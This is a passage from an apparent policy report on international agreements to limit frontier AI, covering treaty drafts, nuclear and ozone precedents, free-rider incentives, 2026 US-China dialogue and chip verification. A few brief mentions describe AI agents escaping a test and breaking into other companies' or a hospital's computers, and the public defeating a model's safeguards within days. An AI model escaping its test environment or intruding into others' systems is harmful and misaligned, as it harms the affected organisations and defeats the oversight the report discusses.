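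The proposal also lacks a voting rule, which leaves open whether training could continue if the American institute were satisfied with a model and its Chinese counterpart were not. China had no single official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, and researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that shared the work. A drafter would have to name the institutes that vote, set the majority they need and give them a deadline.

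### A halt led by the United States and China

MIRI's draft would forbid the South Korean project. The company could keep using existing models and train small ones freely. For a medium-sized training run, it would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Governments would have 120 days to move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared facilities. They would then have to update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

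The draft would also ban research on more powerful or more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, on better AI chips, and on training methods that could escape monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. MIRI says restricting research is normally a bad idea but thinks it is unavoidable here, because better algorithms could eventually make dangerous AI possible even on home computers.

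Some people who want a halt may find the draft too lenient because it leaves AI chips intact, and a government that broke the treaty could use them immediately. If the members destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give others time to intervene. MIRI prefers monitoring because it preserves the use of today's AI, but the treaty then depends heavily on inspectors noticing a breach quickly.

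Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a member state of the agreement. Nuclear controls offer a precedent for including Taiwan without membership. It does not belong to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

### Scope, voting and changes to thresholds

Trager and colleagues' proposal excludes AI that a state builds under its own authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect arms control to take longer. This makes agreement easier, but it would let a government escape the rules by moving a project to its defence ministry. MIRI's proposal covers military computing and allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. Other members may find that unfair, and violations would be easiest to hide at the sites with the lightest checks.

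A ban on superintelligence also needs a definition that officials can apply. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, but nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition. The draft therefore treats anyone who exceeds its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. An accuser would need to prove the size of a training run but not the developer's intent.

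Trager and colleagues would reserve some seats on the board for whichever countries have the most advanced AI industries at the time. The IAEA does the same for ten countries with advanced nuclear technology. The reserved seats give leading countries a reason to stay and let newcomers gain influence. The remaining seats give a voice to countries that only use the technology.

MIRI's draft concentrates power much more. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would appoint the director-general of a technical body that runs the agreement day to day. The Council's decisions would need both countries' consent, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The two could also amend the treaty by themselves, while other members could only make suggestions.

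MIRI argues that letting a two-country council set the obligations reflects where power over AI lies and keeps decisions quick. But France or India would be accepting obligations that two other countries could rewrite at any time. They would probably demand council seats before joining, and each new seat would add a veto.

Any special inspection of a suspected site would also need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would learn something from a refusal, but not what was at the site. MIRI expects both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well.

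Compute thresholds need a faster amendment procedure than the rest of a treaty. Under MIRI's draft, the director-general could change the training limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and two countries could each veto approval. Suppose a new method cut the compute needed for training to a tenth, and the director-general lowered the limit to match. If either country objected, the old limit would return a month later, even though training runs within it could now achieve what once took ten times as much compute. The veto prevents hasty loosening, but it also lets one country block necessary tightening. Drafters could avoid this by letting an emergency cut stand until both countries agreed to lift it.

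### Money, secrets and disputes

Under MIRI's draft, the council members, initially the United States and China, would fund the technical body. This spares poorer countries the expense but lets either power cripple inspections by withholding its share. A small fee on chips would provide a steadier income. If Nvidia makes 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, a $100 fee on each would raise $590 million while adding little to the price.

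Inspectors of AI developers would learn things that competitors want to know. Trager and colleagues address this by letting only the national regulator inspect a company, while the international organisation checks the regulator. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, a developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to open all its code and data to the technical body, under supervision and with safeguards against copying. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments. A French developer could fairly object that two foreign governments would know its methods while its own government might not.

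The IAEA faced a similar problem with intelligence reports. After the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq in the early 1990s, the agency began to consider information from national intelligence services. It restricted access to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. Governments could also brief the director-general in private. Trager and colleagues think such precautions would help with AI but would not persuade governments to share their most valuable technical secrets. A government that withheld these secrets might recommend a stricter standard without explaining why it was necessary, and the others would have to decide whether to trust it.

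MIRI's draft also sets short deadlines for disputes because AI develops quickly. An accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days for an explanation under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council decides. An accused country with a seat on the council can veto a finding against itself. A stricter rule would exclude the accused country from the vote, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept one.

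Under the certification plan, each government could act on its own judgement. Britain did this in 2015, when it stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after an airliner that had taken off there crashed. Acting alone is fast, but it lets a government disguise protection for its own companies as a safety measure. World trade law allows restrictions for safety or security but forbids arbitrary discrimination, so an excluded country could at least challenge the decision, though a ruling would probably come too late to prevent lost sales.

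### Leaving the agreement and relaxing its limits

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the exit clauses of eight treaties and groups of related treaties on weapons and the environment. None specifies the conditions for ending its restrictions once they have achieved their purpose. Most instead set terms for a country that wants to leave early. The NPT lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Biological Weapons Convention also requires three months' notice, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

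Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a data centre for frontier training so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a frontier training run and started building such a data centre, members with a longer notice period could fall behind before they were free to respond.

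MIRI worries more about a country that leaves. Its draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A country that kept 100,000 H100s and ran them at 40% of full speed could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a month. Surrendering the chips therefore matters more than the length of the notice, but it would be hard for anyone to enforce against the United States or China.

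Members also need to know when they can safely relax the limits. MIRI suggests several conditions, including years of success in solving problems of AI alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend), a scientific consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions are sensible, but two governments could disagree about whether the same research met them.

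Finke finds that conditions for lifting restrictions tend to be weak evidence of safety when they are easy to verify. Anyone can tell when five years have passed, but AI may be no safer by then. A period without accidents is also weak evidence, because more powerful models could still be dangerous, and someone who wanted to prolong the restrictions could cause an accident deliberately. Direct tests of safety can also mislead. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

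Finke therefore proposes that the limits last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. A government that wanted to resume development would have an incentive to reject every proposal and then refuse the extension.

MIRI's draft has no end date, so one council member could prolong the halt indefinitely by blocking a decision to lift it. The default outcome of a deadlock may matter more than the list of conditions. Raising the limit in small steps, with a period of testing after each, would make deadlock less serious, whether it prolongs the halt or ends it.

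### What the nuclear precedents achieved

The IAEA began work in 1957, and the NPT entered into force in 1970. Under the treaty, five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being but promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members gave up the right to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

Nearly every country belongs to the NPT, which has about 190 parties, and Belfield counted 178 of the 193 UN members in the IAEA in 2024. Inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty is part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the expense of building a bomb.

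The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also had clear failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and continued despite UN sanctions. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons.

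Inspections also developed slowly. The first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the standard inspection agreement came in the early 1970s. The IAEA did not adopt its model agreement for finding undeclared material until 1997, 40 years after it began work. An AI agency that developed this slowly would be of little use for most of its early years.

Belfield answers the common objection that AI is software, while uranium is a material that inspectors can weigh. Belfield replies that training a frontier model requires huge amounts of hardware and electricity, so inspectors can monitor it much as they monitor uranium enrichment. This is a good answer for training, but it does not apply to the finished model, because the weights, unlike a bomb, are a file that a thief can copy.

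The compute needed for a given AI capability has also fallen threefold every year, and nuclear inspectors have never had to deal with a limit that changes like this. For inspection purposes, the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. If it fell as fast as the compute has, about 100 grams would be enough after five years.

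An AI treaty would also differ from the NPT in who has to accept inspectors. The NPT makes inspections compulsory for countries without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers share an interest in keeping others from getting them. Trager and colleagues point out that the leading AI countries have no such common position, and that inspectors would have to examine the most advanced companies in the world. Inspections under an AI treaty would therefore begin with the United States and China, the countries most able to refuse them.

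The usefulness of the nuclear model depends on how much failure the world could survive. Four countries have acquired nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no nuclear war has followed. MIRI believes that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. If so, an AI regime with the treaty's record would not be good enough. If the main danger is misuse of models by criminals or terrorists, a regime that got most countries to address the problem would still be well worth having.

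### Objections to strict agreements

A long halt would give up the benefits of better AI. MIRI replies that people could keep using existing models, and that its draft allows exemptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and other safe uses. This would reduce the loss but not remove it, because general-purpose models increasingly do scientific work themselves. MIRI also thinks the halt might have to last for decades, and a treatment delayed by 20 years would come too late for the patients who needed it in the meantime.

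MIRI accepts this drawback because it thinks even a 10% risk of human extinction would be intolerable. In a 2023 survey that it cites, 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Most put it lower, and all these figures are opinions, because nobody can measure the risk. The halt is easy to justify for someone who believes the risk is 10%, but much harder at one in 10,000, where the argument depends on how much weight one gives to the lives of future generations.

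Others accept the danger but think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves. MIRI answers that the first systems able to help might not be trustworthy, and that more capable ones would pose the same risk they were supposed to solve. That is a good reason not to rely on automated research, but it doesn't show that the halt must last for decades. It is therefore a stronger argument for reviewing the halt regularly than for setting any particular length.

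A strict treaty would also concentrate a great deal of power. In MIRI's draft, two governments would decide who may train even a medium-sized model and what researchers may study. MIRI replies that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people at a private company could control a superintelligence. This reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. If it is far off, the treaty would concentrate power now to prevent something that might never happen.

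Authoritarian governments could abuse the controls on research. Officials would keep track of where researchers work and could interview them or place auditors in their organisations. The draft forbids teaching or publishing prohibited research, and a government could use that rule to silence a critic who works on computers. MIRI admits that its definition of AI may be too broad and needs refinement to exclude things like spellcheckers.

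The United States has some experience with such rules. Since 1946, its law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it is produced, even if a private citizen produces it. In 1979 the government sued a magazine to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech.

MIRI suggests narrow powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards, and its draft agreement requires member countries to offer asylum to people who report violations. A right of appeal to an independent court would help researchers in democracies but would do little where courts obey the government, as they do in one country that would have a permanent seat on the council.

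### Objections to weak agreements

A weak agreement may attract many members without affecting the countries that matter most. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has 95 signatories, and none of them has nuclear weapons. Under the Paris Agreement, governments had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but by September only 57 of 194 had done so. Trager and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others which found that treaties mostly fail to achieve their aims, and that those tied to trade or finance do better. An AI agreement that doesn't affect access to chips or markets would probably fail too. It could also do harm if governments used it as an excuse not to pass stricter laws of their own.

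Supporters of a modest start reply that weak agreements can be strengthened later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed its members to research and cooperation on protecting the ozone layer, and set no limits on the chemicals that damage it. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to do the same for AI with a framework convention, a broad treaty whose members fill in the details later.

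Ozone loss was gradual, however, so the world could safely wait two years for limits. Finke would therefore reverse the order for AI and impose restrictions first, while experts work out when to relax them. That order is safer if dangerous systems are close, but governments are much less likely to accept it.

Negotiations can be quick when governments want a result. In late 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the Chicago Convention, which created the UN's aviation agency. They agreed that aviation needed common rules, and few stood to lose from them. The United States and China do not yet agree that frontier AI needs any binding limits. Even MIRI concedes that the political will for the treaty it proposes does not exist, and it suggests starting with smaller steps, such as setting up direct lines between American and Chinese officials and sharing the locations of data centres.

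Whether such steps lead to further agreements depends partly on how the first one is written. Scholefield and colleagues report that the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas recommend listing a framework convention's later protocols from the start, with a timetable for negotiating them. A first AI agreement could, for example, require a register of chips within one year and trial inspections within two. If governments missed the first deadline, it would be clear early on that the agreement was not expanding as planned.

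## Bringing states into an agreement and keeping them there

A government may believe that limits on frontier AI would benefit everyone and still prefer that only other governments accept them. It would then be safer because of their restraint while its own companies carried on as before, which economists call free riding.

### The free-rider game

Suppose two states are deciding whether to limit AI training. Each state that limits training gives both states a benefit of 2, because a disaster that could cross borders becomes less likely, but it loses 3 in business and military advantage. If both limit training, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one does, it gets 2 − 3 = −1, while the other gets 2.

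| What a state does | What the other does | Payoff without a penalty | Payoff if members penalise non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Complies | 1 | 1 |
| Stays out | Complies | 2 | 0 |
| Complies | Stays out | −1 | −1 |
| Stays out | Stays out | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, each state gets 1 more by staying out than by complying, whatever the other state does. Both therefore stay out and get 0, although both would be better off if both complied.

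The last column shows the payoffs if a complying state can impose a loss of 2 on a non-party, for instance by refusing to sell it chips. Defecting from a working agreement now yields 0 instead of 2, so both states prefer to remain. But the penalty cannot start an agreement, because a state that joins alone still gets −1. Hurting the other state does not reduce its own costs.

Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement takes effect only when enough states have ratified it, so its limits do not bind the first to ratify until enough others follow. If the agreement needs both states, a state that refuses to ratify gets a payoff of 0, while one that ratifies gets 1 if the other also ratifies and 0 if it does not. The penalty is still necessary once the limits apply, because each state could then gain by quietly breaking them.

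With more states, the drafters have to choose how many must ratify before the agreement takes effect. Suppose each member still gives up 3 and provides a benefit of 2 to every state, itself included, but can impose a loss of only 0.25 on each outsider. A member then gains 1 by leaving, before penalties. In a group of five, the other four would impose a total loss of exactly 1, so a member would do equally well by staying or leaving. In a group of six, the loss would be 1.25, and members would stay. The clause should therefore require at least six ratifications. It should not require ratification by every state in the world, because any one of them could then block the agreement.

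An AI agreement could take effect only once the states that have joined hold a set share of the world's computing power. If it required only six states, they could all be countries without advanced chips, and the agreement would change nothing. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the first report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. On those figures, a threshold above 85% could not be met without both countries, which would give each of them a veto.

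The numbers in the game depend on what a government believes about AI. If it thinks an uncontrolled system built by its own companies could kill its own citizens, it may put the benefit of its own restraint at 4 and would comply even if no other country did. MIRI's case for a halt rests on such a belief. A government that expects to win a race for superintelligence may instead put its loss from complying at 5. It would then be worse off even if everyone complied, and no clause would make joining worthwhile. Evidence about the danger may therefore do more than any penalty to bring in the leading countries.

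Governments also deal with each other year after year, which usually favours cooperation. If a state cheats and its partner responds by abandoning the agreement, the state loses as much in every later year as it gained in the first. This is a good reason to comply with a fishing quota, but a weaker reason to comply with an agreement on frontier AI, because a government might hope that a year's lead would become permanent.

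### What the Montreal Protocol did

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used both a minimum-participation clause and penalties for non-parties. To take effect, it needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They later restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party was exempt from these bans if it showed that it met the protocol's limits.

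The protocol also offered help. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay their reductions by ten years. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay for the switch to substitutes, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals.

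Nobody can say exactly how much of this was due to the trade bans. China and India demanded money and joined after they were promised it, while South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined shortly before the export ban began. Members rarely had to use the bans, as the game predicts when a penalty works.

Ozone was easier to regulate by international agreement than AI is. Chemical companies found substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals within a few years, so complying became cheap. Frontier models have no comparable substitute, and states lose more by giving them up as the models improve. The ozone-depleting chemicals also had little military value.

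Customs officers can test a refrigerator for a banned ozone-depleting chemical, but they cannot test for one that was used to make a product and is no longer in it, as with circuit boards cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 the members of the Montreal Protocol decided that banning imports of such products was not feasible. The certification plan's ban on imports made with uncertified AI would be hard to enforce for the same reason. Chips are the closest counterpart to the ozone-depleting chemicals themselves.

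Unlike the countries outside the Montreal Protocol, China could do a lot of damage in return to members that limited trade with it. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting critical minerals to the United States was due to expire in late November, and that its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the newest American chip rule. If a penalty would hurt members as much as the non-party, they may not impose it, and a non-party that expects this will not be deterred. Trade limits are therefore more likely to work on countries that need foreign chips than on China or the United States.

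### What members can offer

An inducement works only if members can withhold it from outsiders. Safety research that anyone can read makes the world safer but gives no government a reason to join. Chips are a much better inducement because members can refuse to supply them to outsiders. For a country such as Brazil or Malaysia, a guaranteed supply could be worth more than the right to train a frontier model it could not afford.

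A country could take the chips and then leave the agreement. Sellers can reduce this risk by delivering them in instalments. A country promised 100,000 chips in four equal annual instalments would give up 75,000 by leaving after the first. Members could instead rent out computing power, but the customer would then bear all the risk of being cut off unfairly.

Access to models raises the same question of trust. A government that agreed not to build frontier models would depend on those that did, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how suddenly foreign users can lose access. A serious offer would include a notice period, continued access to models already in use and reasons for any interruption. Storing copies of the weights in the customer's country would be a firmer guarantee, but each additional copy would increase the risk of theft. Members can share some benefits at less risk,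 for instance by warning each other's hospitals and power companies early about software flaws that a model has found.

Security guarantees helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because countries such as Japan and South Korea could rely on American protection. But Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances made in 1994 by Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it 20 years later. An AI guarantee might include help during a cyberattack and access to the best defensive models. Allies could test such a guarantee in joint exercises, which makes it more believable than a promise to go to war. No third country can protect the United States or China from the other, so each would have to rely on the other's restraint and on evidence of it.

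### What smaller states can ask for

Some middle powers have considerable bargaining power because the leading countries need their cooperation. The Netherlands makes the essential lithography machines, South Korea makes memory chips, and Britain has some of the most experienced model testers. In return, they could ask for a vote on thresholds, the results of safety tests on models their citizens use, and consultation before a cut-off. Each will get less if it negotiates alone, because the United States can offer one of them a better deal than the others.

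Poorer countries have different priorities. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. The UN's scientific panel added that countries are divided by unequal influence over how AI develops as well as by unequal access to it.

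The Montreal Protocol suggests that countries could ask for more time to comply and a fund with fixed contributions. The fund could pay for computing power at universities and for training officials to assess models or inspect data centres. Voting rights would matter too, because a recipient country without a vote can lose the money whenever donors change their minds.

Besides signing, any of these countries with cheap power could refuse to host the chips of a developer that wanted to escape strict rules. Paying a state just to sign would achieve little if it has no large data centres and no plans for any. It would make more sense to pay once it has passed a law, set up a chip register or trained its inspectors, because these would still be useful if a developer arrived later.

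### What governments have agreed so far

No existing agreement requires a government to limit frontier training, so none has yet had to overcome the free-rider problem. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The signatories agreed to identify shared risks and cooperate on research, but each remained free to choose its own policies.

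The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. This low threshold suits a human rights treaty, because a state can protect its own citizens' rights whether or not others do the same. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They can also choose how to apply its principles to private companies. A frontier AI treaty with similar exemptions would leave out many of the projects that other states fear most.

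The UN has the widest membership. Its General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, the first AI forum to include all 193 member states along with companies and researchers. The panel warned that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. This makes it easier for rival governments to accept the panel's findings, but somebody else has to decide what to do about them. The Dialogue has no power to make that decision, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent a White House adviser to the Geneva session, where he or she emphasised adoption and economic growth.

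China has started its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. China and 28 partners, mainly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026), signed the agreement to establish it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference there in July 2026. At the conference, Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards. The organisation presents itself mainly as a way to cooperate on innovation, so it answers the poorer countries' wish for help more directly than a safety treaty would. It could later give China a group of supporters in a negotiation, or produce a rival set of rules.

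The main American grouping, Pax Silica, is about supply chains. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The State Department is planning a system to certify the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama. Tanner and colleagues put the available funding at $1 million to $50 million for each of three projects.

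Pax Silica offers its members faster customs clearance, an incentive that outsiders do not get, so it already has part of what a chip agreement would need. But its members have made no commitments to each other about the safety of models. At the June meeting, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. To turn the group into a safety agreement, Washington would have to change its aims as well as its rules.

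### The US-China dialogue of September 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have begun to talk directly. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks would serve US interests by revealing more about China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials can hope to learn the same about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but also to disclose little.

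Before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's announcement of the result. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives China's version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) presents both.

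| | US version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | A two-way communication channel for SI incidents | A two-way communication channel for AI incidents |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version still uses "AI". The difference matters little while the two terms mean the same thing, but it could matter in a binding agreement. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, and a duty limited to those systems would not cover today's models.

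Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and an early call from the United States could prevent retaliation. If the agents broke into another American company instead, as happened with Hugging Face, China would have less need to know and the United States would have more reason to keep quiet.

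An alert channel is easier to agree on than a limit on training because both sides benefit from avoiding a mistaken war, and neither has to give up a model. But reporting an accident reveals a weakness, so a government may wait until it is sure the other side has noticed. The Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 on which nuclear accidents they had to report immediately. A government may also refuse to answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

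The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the direct alert channel between the two countries as still in development.

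Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies and three days after Washington issued its new chip rule. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention the incident channel or any agreement on military AI.

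Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as AsiaOne reported. These commitments differ, because a drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, but a single strike may not be a major action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

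A narrower precedent dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their public accounts. The Shenzhen understanding would go much further, but so far only one side has described it. A written text from both governments would be the simplest evidence that they mean the same thing. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump ordered officials to update in June, would also have to reflect the understanding.

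In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that the technology has harmful elements that need careful management (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken the same position in September, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Stan, the United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

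A deal between two governments would avoid Trump's objection to a global authority, but not his other objection. In September he was also reluctant to add guardrails that might reduce the American lead. In terms of the game, he expects to lose a lot by complying, so a penalty for staying out would have to be very large to change his decision. No other country could easily impose one.

Xi's position is also partly self-interested. China has much less computing power than the United States, so shared limits would restrain the United States more. After the September visit, his foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that fairness in the relationship means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)), which is easy to read as a criticism of the chip controls. The proposal may still be sound, and American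 negotiators could test how serious China is by asking which of its own incidents it would report.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), so they will have to split their time between AI, tariffs and chips, and either side could suspend the AI dialogue to gain an advantage on trade. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working. To change that, they could name the offices that will answer, agree on two or three kinds of incident that always require a call, and send a test message, none of which requires settling a larger dispute.

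## Checking that parties comply

A government that limits its own AI companies will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors have to track new chips from the factory to a monitored site, find the chips that already exist, and confirm that monitored sites do only what the agreement allows. The eight proposals they compared concentrate on monitored sites, although the search for hidden chips is likely to fail first.

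### One inspection cycle

Suppose Canada has joined an agreement that bans training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It declares 100,000 H100s at eight sites and lists each site's owner, location, power supply and chip serial numbers.

The body that runs the agreement compares this declaration with the manufacturers' records, which show 112,000 H100s delivered to Canada. Canada can document that 5,000 of them later went abroad and that owners scrapped another 3,000, but 4,000 are still missing from the declaration. At 40% of full speed, 4,000 H100s could reach the limit in 73 days, so the body asks Canada to explain.

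Inspectors visit the declared sites. At a site with 10,000 chips, they check the serial numbers of 300 chosen at random. If 1% of the declared chips were missing, this check would have a 95% chance of detecting the absence of at least one of them. The inspectors also seal the server cabinets and install cameras.

They then need to know how the chips are being used. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the operator can prove how it used 80% of that capacity, the remaining 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is too little for a banned run. But two such sites would together have 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP unexplained, which is enough, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained capacity across the country. Specialists call this compute accounting. It becomes much harder with a lower limit. Under MIRI's proposed ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the operator of just one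 such site would have to explain about 97% of its capacity.

Suppose a former employee of an importer reports servers in an undeclared warehouse, and the inspecting body orders a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such visits with as little as 12 hours' warning, but no member requested one in its first 25 years, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation. An AI agreement would need to make these visits routine enough that a request is not taken as an accusation.

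In the warehouse, inspectors find 3,500 of the missing chips still in their boxes, because the importer went bankrupt. The body finds that Canada broke its duty to declare them but did not exceed the training limit. The 500 chips still missing would need 19 months to reach that limit, so the body keeps the case open without accusing anyone. If Canada had refused entry, the body would have had less evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a violation in itself and presume that the country is hiding something, as nuclear inspectors can.

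The inspection body should grade its findings by how certain they are, because false alarms can outnumber real violations. Suppose it checks 500 sites a year, five of which are cheating. If its methods catch 90% of cheating sites and wrongly flag 2% of honest ones, it will flag four or five cheating sites and about ten honest ones. A flag should therefore lead to a second check by a different method before anyone considers penalties.

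### Tracking new chips

New chips are the easiest to follow because so few plants make them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip there and follow it through packaging and testing to a monitored data centre. If a plant refused to take part, the members could stop supplying it with equipment.

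The basic tool is a registry of every chip's owner and location, which Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set up in less than a year. A registry contains only what people report, so inspectors have to compare it with factory records and with chips they have seen. Customs data can also reveal suspicious trade routes, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this analysis as usable today. Border detectors can't find chips the way they find uranium, because chips give off no radiation.

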